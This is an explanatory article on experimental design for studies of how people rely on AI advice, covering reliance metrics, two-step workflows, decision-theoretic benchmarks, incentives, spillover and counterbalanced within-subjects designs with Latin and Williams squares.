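# Designing controlled experiments on how people use AI advice: counterbalancing, planted model errors and ground-truth controls

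## What experiments on AI-assisted decisions measure

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist might read a chest X-ray with the model's finding beside it, or a student adviser might see which second-year students the model predicts will drop out. The recommendations help if people follow them when they are right and overrule them when they are wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and medicine test whether people do this in controlled experiments, giving them a series of cases with AI advice and recording how they use it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on such experiments.

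Most of these experiments have the same basic structure. In a study of chest X-rays, for example, a participant judges whether each image shows pneumonia. Each X-ray is an item, meaning one case to judge. The participant sees the image and the AI's answer, records an answer and goes on to the next image. The experimenters then have three answers for every item: the reference answer, the AI's answer and the participant's answer. The reference answer, often called the ground truth, is the one they treat as correct when scoring. It may be a recorded outcome, such as whether a student dropped out, or the verdict of a panel of experts.

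Researchers measure the AI's accuracy by comparing its answers with the reference answers, and they measure the accuracy of the person working with the AI by comparing that person's answers with the same reference answers. They measure the agreement rate by comparing the person's answers with the AI's. Because the agreement rate does not use the reference answers, it cannot show whether the person was right to agree.

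### The two-by-two table

On a yes-or-no question the AI is right or wrong and the person follows or rejects its advice, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose that the reader judges 100 X-rays and that the AI is right on 80 of them. The counts are invented:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 68 (correct adherence) | 9 (over-reliance) |
| Advice rejected | 12 (under-reliance) | 11 (corrective override) |
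| Total | 80 | 20 |

Dividing each count by the total of its column turns it into a conditional rate, that is, a rate among the items on which the AI was right, or among those on which it was wrong:

- correct adherence = followed, given that the AI is right = 68/80 = 85%
- under-reliance = rejected, given that the AI is right = 12/80 = 15%
- over-reliance = followed, given that the AI is wrong = 9/20 = 45%
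- corrective override = rejected, given that the AI is wrong = 11/20 = 55%

The rates in each column add up to 100%, so one number per column is enough to describe the reader, but one number for the whole table is not. This reader agreed with the AI on 77 of 100 items and got 79 right, one fewer than the AI alone. Another reader who agreed on 77 items could have got anywhere from 57 to 97 right, depending on which 23 recommendations they rejected. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with a wider range. If the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

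The rate of over-reliance also depends on the denominator. The nine cases are 9% of all trials but 45% of the 20 trials in which the AI was wrong, which were the only ones where the reader could over-rely. If the AI were wrong on 40 trials and the reader's habits stayed the same, over-reliance would double to 18% of all trials but remain at 45% of the trials in which the AI was wrong.

The two ways of counting can give very different pictures of the same real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with advice that a language model had produced beforehand. Three car experts supplied the reference answers, and the researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them. Participants rejected correct advice on 20.8% of all trials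 and wrong advice on 9.7%. The researchers conclude that an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. That is correct, but participants also saw three times as much correct advice as wrong advice. They rejected about 28% of the correct advice and about 39% of the wrong advice, which shows that they could tell the two apart slightly.

The same experiment also shows accuracy and over-reliance rising together. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, with an explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% with the overall verdict alone and 66.9% with the full display, so judged by accuracy alone, the full display was a success. Correct adherence was also higher with the full display (77.4% against 67.8%), but corrective override was lower (35.4% against 43.8%), which means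 over-reliance was higher (about 65% against 56%). People with the full display agreed more with both good and bad advice, and they scored better because most of the advice was good. The rise in over-reliance is less certain than the rise in correct adherence, because outcomes across the experiment's four groups differed clearly on items where the AI was right, but not detectably on the much smaller number where it was wrong. Even with the full display, accuracy stayed below the 75% that a participant would have reached by following every recommendation.

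Judging whether an over-reliance rate of 45% or 65% is a failing requires a benchmark of rational behaviour, because the answer depends on what the person could have known at the time.

### One step or two

A reader who would have said "pneumonia" without help, and who then sees the AI say "pneumonia", is still counted in the table's top row as having followed the advice. In a one-step workflow, where the advice appears at the same time as the item, the data cannot distinguish this reader from one whom the AI persuaded.

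In a two-step workflow, the participant answers alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer, so researchers can compare the answers before and after the advice. Psychologists had long used this design, called the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. The participant reads a person's profile, makes a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction then appears with an explanation, and the participant has to pick out the features that the AI highlighted, to show that they read it. Finally, the participant makes a second prediction and rates their confidence again.

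Suppose that the invented X-ray reader worked this way, and never abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed. Where the AI was right, the reader's first answer matched it on 60 items out of 80, and the reader switched to the AI's answer on 8 of the remaining 20. Where the AI was wrong, the first answer matched it on 5 items out of 20, and the reader switched on 4 of the remaining 15. These counts add up to the same table as before, and they also yield the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes over to the AI:

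switch fraction = (8 + 4) / (20 + 15) = 12/35 = 34%

In five of the nine cases of over-reliance, the reader had made the same mistake unaided. In the other four, the reader changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one. Some researchers count only these four. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct first answer to match wrong advice, on the ground that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice already agree. Two measures follow from this stricter definition. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects when the AI is right (8/20 = 40%), and relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that the person keeps when the AI is wrong (11/15 = 73%).

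Anyone reading these studies therefore has to check the denominator, because the same behaviour can produce different over-reliance rates. The table gives the invented reader a rate of 45%. If we count only the correct first answers that the reader gave up, out of all those that wrong advice contradicted, the rate is 4/15, or 27%. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, divide such cases by all initial disagreements, which here gives 4/35, or 11%.

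When the answer is a number, a person can also move part of the way. A common measure for this is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If a reader first puts a child's bone age at 100 months, the AI says 120 and the reader settles on 110, the weight is 10/20 = 0.5. Zero means that the person ignored the advice and one means that the person adopted it outright. As *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes, the ratio can also fall below zero or rise above one, and it becomes unstable when the advice lies close to the first answer. A reader who starts at 119, hears 120 and ends at 122 gets a weight of 3, for a change that hardly matters. (The appendix of Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down. In that form, a person who does not budge has a weight of something divided by zero.)

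The average weight of advice also depends on how researchers count people who don't revise their answers. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing a pension portfolio, the mean was 0.51 among people who revised their choice and 0.41 when the 77 who did not were included as zeros. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) separately reports how often people changed their answer and the weight of advice among those who did.

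The two-step workflow has become the usual choice in research on whether reliance is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they examined. But asking people for an answer before they see the advice may change how they treat it, and some designers recommend the workflow for that reason, to make people think before they look. Because the workflow may alter the reliance it is used to measure, its effect needs to be tested separately, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) did in *Not All Trust is the Same*.

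The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the data of 298. Participants imagined that they worked in a student support office and judged, from grades and background data, whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The students were real, and their records supplied the correct answers. The researchers simulated the AI by fixing its answers in advance. They made 4 of the 15 wrong at random, which gave an accuracy of 73%, close to the 70% that people had achieved alone in a pre-study. In the main study, 152 participants worked in one step and 146 in two, and about half of each group also saw which three features of the student most strongly supported the AI's prediction. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were correct.

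Participants agreed with the AI on 73.3% of items overall, and those in the two-step group switched in 34.7% of the cases where they initially disagreed with it. The two-step group was right on 67% of items before seeing the advice. Final accuracy across the whole sample was 73%, the same as the AI's. Unexpectedly, over-reliance was higher in the two-step group than in the one-step group (a coefficient of 0.46 on the log-odds scale, p = .001). If the groups were coded as 0 and 1, as is usual, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step group. Explanations made no detectable difference to over-reliance.

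Earlier results had suggested the opposite. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's findings on an X-ray from the start agreed with them more than those who first gave a provisional reading, even when the AI was inaccurate. Spillner and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which requiring participants to answer first reduced over-reliance. They argue that indifferent participants could not explain their own result, because someone who did not care would accept the AI's answer in the one-step version and keep their first answer in the two-step version, which would produce the opposite pattern. That seems right, but all participants saw the same 15 students, so the finding rests on four wrong AI answers, and another four might have produced a different result. Specialists reading X-rays may also hold on to a first judgement more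 firmly than online participants guessing about strangers' degrees.

These findings show that the workflow can raise or lower the rate of over-reliance, but not which workflow generally leads to more. A rate from a two-step experiment is therefore poor evidence about a clinic where the advice is on the screen from the start.

### Reliance, trust and mental models

Everything so far concerns reliance, which is how a person behaves in response to the advice. Trust is an attitude, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. A mental model is a person's beliefs about how the AI reaches its answers and when it fails. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and probe mental models with quizzes or with forward simulation, in which participants predict what the AI will answer.

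The three can vary independently. A tired doctor who does not trust a system may still follow it because checking its advice would take ten minutes, and a user may know where a model fails and still miss the failure when it happens. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the reasons besides trust for relying on a system. Self-assessment is also an unreliable guide to mental models, since Lai and colleagues note that people often believe they understand a model better than they do.

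A questionnaire about trust at the end of the session is a poor substitute for counting how often participants agree with the AI. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of .25 between reported trust and the agreement rate, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Participants who felt that they knew little about the subject reported less trust but relied on the AI just as much. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance.

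Even if trust scores correlated more strongly with reliance, they could not separate over-reliance from under-reliance. A trust score is one number per person, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance depend on which items the person followed the AI on. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants rated how connected they felt to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy (r = .26) and also with more over-reliance (r = .22), so an experimenter cannot use the ratings to tell whether an interface has led people to follow good advice or bad. Questionnaires are still useful for measuring attitudes, such as whether staff will tolerate a system at all.

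### How much the designs vary

Lai and colleagues found little common practice among experiments on AI-assisted decisions. The tasks in their survey involve bail decisions, chest X-rays, house prices, speed dating, jelly beans in a jar and medicines for imaginary aliens. Researchers also define the same task differently. In experiments on reoffending, some ask participants whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, some ask only about violent crime, and some ask for a probability in steps of ten per cent. In several studies, participants never see the AI's prediction, and in several, the researchers wrote the answers themselves instead of using a model. Researchers measure trust with a single question or a long scale, and sometimes they call the agreement rate trust. Many do not publish their questionnaires.

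The later and narrower set of experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed is not much more uniform. Thirteen of the 22 report over-reliance but only eight report under-reliance, seven simulate the AI, and 20 recruit lay people or crowd workers. When two such experiments reach different results on whether explanations help, the cause may be the people, the task, the workflow or the formula rather than the explanations.

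Experimenters must also decide whether each person goes through every condition and in what order, how many of the AI's answers are wrong and when in the session they appear, and how to use the reference answers. Each of these choices can change the rates in the two-by-two table, even when the AI and the people using it stay the same.

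## What a rational decision-maker would do, and why an experiment needs to say so

An X-ray reader who followed wrong advice may still have made a sensible decision. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain, taking an umbrella is the right choice even if the day turns out dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, use an umbrella example to argue that experimenters should compare a decision with the best choice the available information allowed, not with the outcome. Experimenters can therefore call people's decisions flawed only if they gave them enough information to identify the best one, at least in principle.

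### What participants need to know

The argument comes from statistical decision theory, which treats a decision as a choice between actions whose results depend on something uncertain. Experimenters have to specify five things. Hullman and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights:

- the states, meaning the possible facts of the matter (the flight will run late or it won't)
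- the actions open to the participant (book or don't book)
- the signals, meaning what the participant sees before choosing (the route, the airline, the AI's prediction)
- the prior, meaning how likely each state is before any signal arrives (the share of late flights in the study), along with enough about how signals relate to states to update it
- the scoring rule, which gives the points or money that each action earns in each state

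A rational participant combines the prior and the signal by Bayes' rule to get a probability for each state, and then takes the action with the highest expected score.

Leaving out one element can make it impossible to work out the best action. In one version of the flight study, participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents for each wrong decision. They know that the AI is correct for 80% of flights, but not how many flights run late. Suppose that the AI is equally accurate on late and punctual flights. If 500 of 1,000 flights run late, the AI gives 500 delay warnings, of which 400 are right, so a participant with no other information should follow them. If only 100 run late, it gives 260 warnings, of which 80 (31%) are right, so the same participant should ignore them. Participants also see a confidence score, but the description doesn't make clear whether the score takes account of which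 answer the AI gave.

Suppose that people who also see explanations follow more wrong predictions than people who don't. If the experimenters assigned participants to the groups at random, they can conclude that explanations changed behaviour, but not that either group decided badly, because nobody in the study could work out which warnings to heed. Hullman and colleagues suggest either showing participants past flights with known outcomes, or making the confidence score the probability that the prediction for that particular flight is right and telling participants what the score means.

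Once the problem is complete, a shortfall has only a few possible explanations. The participant may have started from the wrong prior, misread the display, updated their beliefs badly, or chosen the wrong action despite correct beliefs. They may also have misunderstood the instructions, which no design can fully rule out.

Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 of the experiments in the survey by Lai and colleagues. Seven dealt with perceptions or tastes, where the standard does not apply. In the other 39, the researchers all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Participants had enough information to find the best decision in every condition of seven studies and in some conditions of three more. Four papers gave too little detail to tell. The remaining 25, or 64%, did not meet the standard. Hullman and colleagues' own figure, "at best" over 70%, counts the four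 unclear cases as failures. Some researchers also compared participants with a perfect score that even a rational agent could not have reached, or quoted an accuracy for the AI that differed from its accuracy on the items in the study.

Hullman and colleagues argue that if an experiment relies on what participants already know about late flights instead of giving them a prior, it also tests how closely their beliefs match the researchers' dataset. They suggest recording each person's unaided answer and making it part of the problem, so that participants decide whether to adopt that answer or the AI's.

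### The best that a person and an AI could do together

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a method of analysis on this idea. They call the switch fraction of the two-step workflow a person's reliance level.

The invented X-ray reader can show how the method works. On 100 X-rays, the reader's first answer matched the AI's 65 times, and 60 of those shared answers were right. They disagreed on the other 35. Suppose now that the AI also marks each answer as confident or unsure, and that the disagreements divide like this:

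| | AI confident | AI unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Reader right | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 35 |

Guo and colleagues compare four scores, here the number of right answers out of 100:

- The rational baseline is the better of the two working alone. The AI gets 60 + 20 = 80 and the reader gets 60 + 15 = 75, so the baseline is 80.
- The rational benchmark is the score of someone who makes the best use of every signal. That person follows the AI when it is confident and keeps the first answer when it is unsure, which gives 60 + 15 + 10 = 85.
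- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score possible at the reader's actual reliance level. The reader switched 12 times. A rational agent limited to 12 switches would spend them all on confident answers and expect 9 to be right. Keeping the first answer on the other 8 confident cases gives 2 more, and on the unsure cases 10 more, so the total is 60 + 9 + 2 + 10 = 81.
- The reader's actual score was 79.

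The five points between baseline and benchmark are the most that combining the two could add, and Guo and colleagues use this gap as their unit:

reliance loss = (85 − 81) / 5 = 0.8

discrimination loss = (81 − 79) / 5 = 0.4

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong items. Here the two add up to more than one because the reader performed below the baseline.

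This reader switched in only 34% of disagreements, while the rational agent would have switched in 57% (20 of 35). The reader also followed 45% of the wrong advice, which could suggest a need for more scepticism, but two-thirds of their switches were right, so discouraging switching in general would probably have lowered the score. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of over-reliance for this reason. They define over-reliance as a reliance level above the rational one, so by their definition this reader under-relies.

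They measure the loss in points because the distance from the ideal reliance level can be misleading. If the person and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level gives the same score on average, so correcting the person's reliance would not improve their score.

The benchmark is harder to estimate from real data than for the invented AI, which has two confidence levels. Every hotel review or court file is different, and one case is not enough to tell how often the AI is right about similar cases. If analysts treat each item as its own category, the benchmark is too high because their rational agent in effect knows the answers, but if they group similar items into clusters, it is too low. Guo and colleagues used the high estimate in their main analysis and report that the low one supported the same conclusions.

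### Three experiments reanalysed

In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They did better, and accepted more of the AI's answers, when the AI gave them more information. Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone outperformed the assisted participants in almost every comparison, and that even the rational benchmark was barely above the AI's score. Their estimate of that benchmark was generous, so the experiment gave people almost no opportunity to improve on the AI, whatever explanation they saw.

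They also found that telling people the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of important words, while reliance loss was similar. This is a little surprising because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review, so one would expect it to affect how often people follow the AI more than which reviews they follow it on.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) made the AI about as accurate as the participants, who answered questions from a law school admission test. People with the AI outperformed both the AI and people alone, but explanations gave no detectable improvement, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the rational agent would have, but this explained very little of their shortfall against that agent. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Lowering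 overall trust would therefore not have helped much, and Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that show where the AI tends to fail. The size of this discrimination loss is less certain than its direction, because a benchmark with almost enough information to identify the answers overstates how well anyone could have judged when to follow the AI.

Fogliato and colleagues (2021) ran the third experiment, which compared one-step and two-step workflows for predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again. They found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the two-step group had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss, so accuracy was similar despite two opposing differences. This comparison is the least reliable of the three because the method requires an unaided answer, which people in a one-step workflow never give.

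Guo and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. It assumes that people choose one of two answers, so it does not suit a bone-age estimate, where a reader can choose a value between their own estimate and the AI's. It also cannot show whether people discriminate poorly because they misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves.

### Whether people need to reason this way

Comparing people with a rational agent that applies Bayes' rule gives researchers a fixed point from which to measure how far people fall short. The comparison may seem unfair, since hardly anyone reading a hotel review applies the rule, but Hullman and colleagues do not expect people to behave even approximately like the agent. Researchers who reject this benchmark need another standard that they can defend as carefully.

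The reply is right about measurement, since a person's score of 79 can be compared with a benchmark of 85 even if that person has never heard of Bayes. But the gap shows room for improvement only if people could in practice extract the same information as the rational agent, and they can't if the agent already knows the answers.

A complete decision problem can also be the wrong one to study. In another imaginary experiment by Hullman and colleagues, participants see election forecasts, say whether they would vote, and earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins. Voting is free and has no effect on the simulated result, so neither choice is better. If voting costs 25 cents, the best choice for anyone who understands the rules is never to vote, which is no use to a researcher interested in voters. Researchers who want to see which goals people bring to a task can leave the best answer undefined,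 as long as they describe the choices without calling them good or bad.

### How payment defines the best answer

The scoring rule sets the standard for a good decision, so paying participants is part of the design. In the first version of the flight study, a participant earns 50 cents for booking a punctual flight and loses $1 for booking a late one. Declining a late flight earns 80 cents, and declining a punctual one costs 50 cents. If a flight has a 40% chance of running late, the expected payments are:

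book: 0.6 × $0.50 − 0.4 × $1.00 = −$0.10

decline: 0.4 × $0.80 − 0.6 × $0.50 = +$0.02

The participant should decline this flight, and any other with more than about a 36% chance of delay. If the researchers then report plain accuracy, they will count that choice as an error six times out of ten, although it was the best choice under the rule participants were following. Hullman and colleagues recommend paying and judging participants by the same rule. Only seven of the 39 studies they examined clearly did so, and at least 14 paid a flat fee, so participants earned the same amount whatever they answered.

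The exception is a study that asks for probabilities and pays by a proper scoring rule, under which people can never expect to gain by misreporting what they believe. One such rule sets a fine equal to the square of the error. Someone who believes that the chance of delay is 40% expects a fine of 0.24 for reporting 40% and 0.40 for reporting zero. If the fine were the size of the error, the same person would expect 0.48 for reporting 40% and 0.40 for reporting zero, so they would expect to pay more for answering honestly. Researchers can take beliefs elicited under a proper rule and score them by a different rule later.

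The relative sizes of the payments determine the best action. Their absolute size can only affect how hard people try, and in these experiments the sums are often small. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) quotes a scheme that paid five cents for a correct prediction and deducted two for a wrong one. At that rate, the X-ray reader who made perfect use of the AI would earn 35 cents more over 100 X-rays than one who copied it every time. Hullman and colleagues note that we should expect rewards to have little effect when using the signals well is worth so little.

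Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers. Base pay is mentioned in 83 and a bonus in 52, but the papers rarely explain how the amounts were chosen. Some studies paid a bonus only above a threshold, such as $5 for more than 65% accuracy. One promised a bonus to at least the top half of participants but paid it to all of them. Only 12 papers discuss how incentives might have affected the results. Among the few studies that varied incentives, one found that rewards affected over-reliance, and another found that the amount at stake made no difference to trust. These results do not necessarily conflict, since the tasks and outcomes also differed.

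Another way to raise the stakes is to present a bonus as money the participant could lose, because people tend to dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tried this with 16 hotel reviews, and the AI was wrong on about half of them. One group expected a fixed payment. The other could lose 80 cents of a possible $2 for each mistake on high-stakes reviews, and 10 cents of a possible $1 on low-stakes ones.

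In the first experiment, with 85 participants, people facing high stakes corrected more of their wrong answers than people on fixed pay when the AI was right (p = .008), and kept their right answers about as often when it was wrong. People facing low stakes gave up more right answers (p = .013). Both differences were tiny, with rank-biserial correlations of .023 and −.021 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, about what guessing would give. A second experiment, with 76 participants and highlighted words to explain the AI's answers, again detected the harm at low stakes (p = .009) but not the benefit of high stakes.

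Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure makes reliance more appropriate, but their evidence is weak. They rejected about three-quarters of submissions for inattention and similar reasons. No group had the same bonus presented as a gain, so the results cannot isolate the effect of framing it as a loss. The high-stakes and low-stakes conditions also seem to have each used a fixed set of reviews. If so, any difference between the conditions could come from the reviews. Three mistakes used up the high-stakes bonus, and people performing at chance would make about four in eight reviews.

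### When one case affects the next

Analyses of these experiments usually treat each item as a separate decision problem, as this section has so far. They assume that giving advice on one case does not change the decision in another, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. A well-known field experiment by Imai and colleagues relied on this assumption. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, decided whether to release arrested people before trial, and saw a risk score for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones.

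In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that a judge's response to a score may depend on earlier cases. They model three possibilities. A judge who rarely sees scores may ignore them to stay consistent. One who sees many high-risk warnings may run out of capacity to act on them. One who learns that earlier scores were wrong may stop trusting them, which makes the AI's error rate part of the treatment.

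In the simplest model of the first possibility, the chance that a judge follows the score when it conflicts with their own view is

chance of following = b + a × (share of earlier cases with a score)

where b is the judge's starting tendency and a is the effect of exposure. Let b be 0.3 and a be 0.4, and suppose that the scores recommend detention in 20 more cases per 100 than the judge would choose alone. If half of the cases come with a score, the judge follows it in 50% of conflicts, and the scores appear to raise detention by 10 percentage points. If every case comes with one, the judge follows it in 70% of conflicts and the rise is 14 points. An experimenter who randomised by case would therefore underestimate the effect of adopting the scores everywhere. With the capacity model the bias is in the other direction, because a judge who sees scores on only half of the cases tires of warnings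 more slowly.

Imai and colleagues tested for such spillover and found no statistically significant effect. Raji and Liu point out that the test reshuffled which cases had scores but kept the share of cases with scores the same, so it could not detect whether judges responded to that share. Mixed models that let some judges follow advice more than others do not solve the problem either, because they cannot show how a judge would behave if every case had a score.

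Raji and Liu also used the Wisconsin data to simulate several judges. When a judge ignored the scores unless at least 60% of cases came with one, changing how the scores were distributed altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulations show how large the bias could be if judges behaved this way, but not whether they do, and Raji and Liu say their models still need testing against real behaviour.

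A participant's response to one case can rationally depend on earlier cases. Hullman and colleagues note that if participants learn the right answer after each case, a rational agent would also learn from it and treat the tenth case differently from the first, so the benchmark has to change over the session too.

To fix this, Raji and Liu propose randomising decision-makers as well as cases, so that some decision-makers always see the scores and others never do. This requires many decision-makers, and the Wisconsin experiment had only one judge.

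## Testing several explanation types on the same people

An experimenter who wants to compare four types of explanation can show each participant one type (a between-subjects design) or all four in turn (a within-subjects design). The within-subjects design often needs only a fraction as many people. Its weakness is carryover. What participants learn under one type of explanation, or a habit they form there, can change how they perform under the next.

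### Why a within-subjects design needs fewer people

One reader may get 90% of X-rays right whatever the AI shows beside the image, and another may get 60%. In a between-subjects design, these differences make the comparison less precise because one group may by chance contain more good readers. In a within-subjects design, the experimenter compares each reader's scores under different explanations, so the reader's underlying skill cancels out.

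The saving follows from the variance of the estimated difference. Suppose that scores under each of two explanation types have variance σ², and that ρ is the correlation between one person's two scores. In a between-subjects design half of the people see each type, so the variance of each group's mean is σ² / (N/2). The two groups are independent, so their variances add up:

between-subjects: σ² / (N/2) + σ² / (N/2) = 4σ² / N(between)

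In a within-subjects design each person contributes the difference between two correlated scores, which has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ). Averaging over everyone gives:

within-subjects: 2σ²(1 − ρ) / N(within)

Setting the two variances equal shows how many people each design needs for the same precision:

N(within) = N(between) × (1 − ρ) / 2

*Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs* (Lakens, 2016) quotes this formula from a textbook by Maxwell and Delaney and explains that it divides by two because every participant provides two data points instead of one. If ρ is 0.5, the within-subjects design needs a quarter as many people, for example 50 instead of 200. Even if ρ is zero, it needs only half as many. With four explanation types, the divisor becomes four because each participant provides four data points. At ρ = 0.5, 50 people then give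 the same precision for each pair of explanations as 400 people split into four groups.

Experimenters have to guess ρ in advance, and it varies a good deal. Guo and Deng (2015), in *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, report that adjusting for users' earlier behaviour reduced the variance in the number of search queries per user by 40–50%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.63 to 0.71. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives an average of only 0.3 for a test of racial bias that people in a study of napping took four times. At 0.3, a two-condition study would need 70 people instead of 50 to match a between-subjects study of 200. The formula also assumes that each person judges the same number of items per condition in both designs. If the session has room for only 40 items, each within-subjects score is based on fewer items, and the saving is smaller.

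### How carryover biases a crossover

The simplest within-subjects design is the two-order crossover. Half of the participants use explanation A for the first block of cases and explanation B for the second, and the other half use B first. Let a and b be the accuracy that people would reach with each explanation if they started with it. Let p be the period effect, meaning the change from the first block to the second that would happen anyway through practice or tiredness. Let c(A) and c(B) be the carryover that each explanation leaves in the next block. The expected scores are then:

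| Order | Block 1 | Block 2 | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | a | b + p + c(A) | (b − a) + p + c(A) |
| BA | b | a + p + c(B) | (b − a) − p − c(B) |

Averaging the last column over the two orders gives the experimenter's estimate:

estimated difference = (b − a) + [c(A) − c(B)] / 2

Counterbalancing cancels the period effect, because the effect helps B in one order and A in the other. Carryover cancels only if both explanations produce the same amount. Otherwise the estimate is off by half the difference between the two carryovers, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce this error.

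Suppose that people get 70% right with A and 74% with B, and that practice adds 3 points to the second block. Suppose also that B teaches them something that raises their later scores by 6 points, whereas A teaches them nothing. People in the AB order score 70 and then 77, so B looks 7 points better. People in the BA order score 74 and then 79, so B looks 5 points worse. Averaging the two orders gives B an advantage of 1 point instead of the true 4, because what people learn from B also raises their scores with A. If this carryover were 10 points, B would appear worse than A.

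The experimenter can check for this by adding each person's two scores and comparing the average totals for the two orders. Both orders contain the same treatment and period effects, so the difference between their average totals estimates c(A) − c(B). In the example, the totals are 147 and 153, which gives the right answer of −6. But this estimate is imprecise because it compares different people, and adding their scores keeps the differences in skill that subtracting would remove. At ρ = 0.5, its variance is 12 times that of the estimated difference between the explanations. A test that finds no significant carryover is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

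Correcting for the estimated carryover also loses the advantage of the design. If we subtract half of the estimated carryover difference from the estimated effect, the second-block scores cancel and only the first-block comparison is left (74 − 70 = 4). A better way to study carryover is to add groups that keep the same condition in both blocks, as in one of the designs that Guo and Deng propose for website experiments. People in the orders AA and BA both use A in the second block, so the difference between their second-block scores estimates the effect of having used B rather than A in the first block.

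### Ordering four explanations

Four explanation types can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Using all 24 equally often, which is called full permutation, puts every type in every position equally often and balances which types came before it. The number of participants must then be a multiple of 24, and excluding a few inattentive people upsets the balance.

A Latin square needs only four orders, in which each type appears once in each position. The easiest one to write down shifts the letters along by one place in each row:

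| Order | Shifted Latin square | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

In the shifted square, B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, and C and D never do. If A teaches people something, B gets nearly all the benefit. The Williams square avoids this because each type comes directly after each of the others exactly once. Its first row starts with A, then takes letters alternately from the start and end of the remaining list B, C, D, which gives A, B, D, C. Each later row replaces every letter in the row above with the next letter, and D becomes A. An odd number of types needs two squares. With three types, the two squares contain all six possible orders, so a Williams design is the same as full permutation.

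If A adds 6 points to the next block and the other types add nothing, B's average in the shifted square rises by 6 × 3/4 = 4.5 points, which could easily make it the apparent winner. In the Williams square, B, C and D each rise by 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 points. Comparisons among those three are fair, but A looks 1.5 points worse than it should against each of them because it never follows itself. Full permutation leaves the same bias. If the benefit lasts for the rest of the session, as learning might, the bias in the Williams square and full permutation rises to 3 points, because each of the other types comes somewhere after A in half of the orders.

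The Williams square lets researchers estimate carryover effects and adjust for them, because each explanation type immediately follows every other type equally often. The adjustment usually assumes that an explanation type has the same carryover effect whichever type comes next.

### Rotating the items

Balancing the order of the explanations doesn't control for how hard the cases are. If everyone sees explanation A with the same ten X-rays, and those happen to be easy, A will look better than it is. Haduong and Smith's experiments on high and low stakes seem to have had this problem with their hotel reviews. Showing each reader every X-ray with all four explanations would fix this, but people would remember the image and their earlier answer.

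Experimenters avoid both problems by rotating the items across participants. With 40 X-rays in four sets of ten, the rotation is another Latin square:

| Participants | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Group 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Group 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Group 4 | D | A | B | C |

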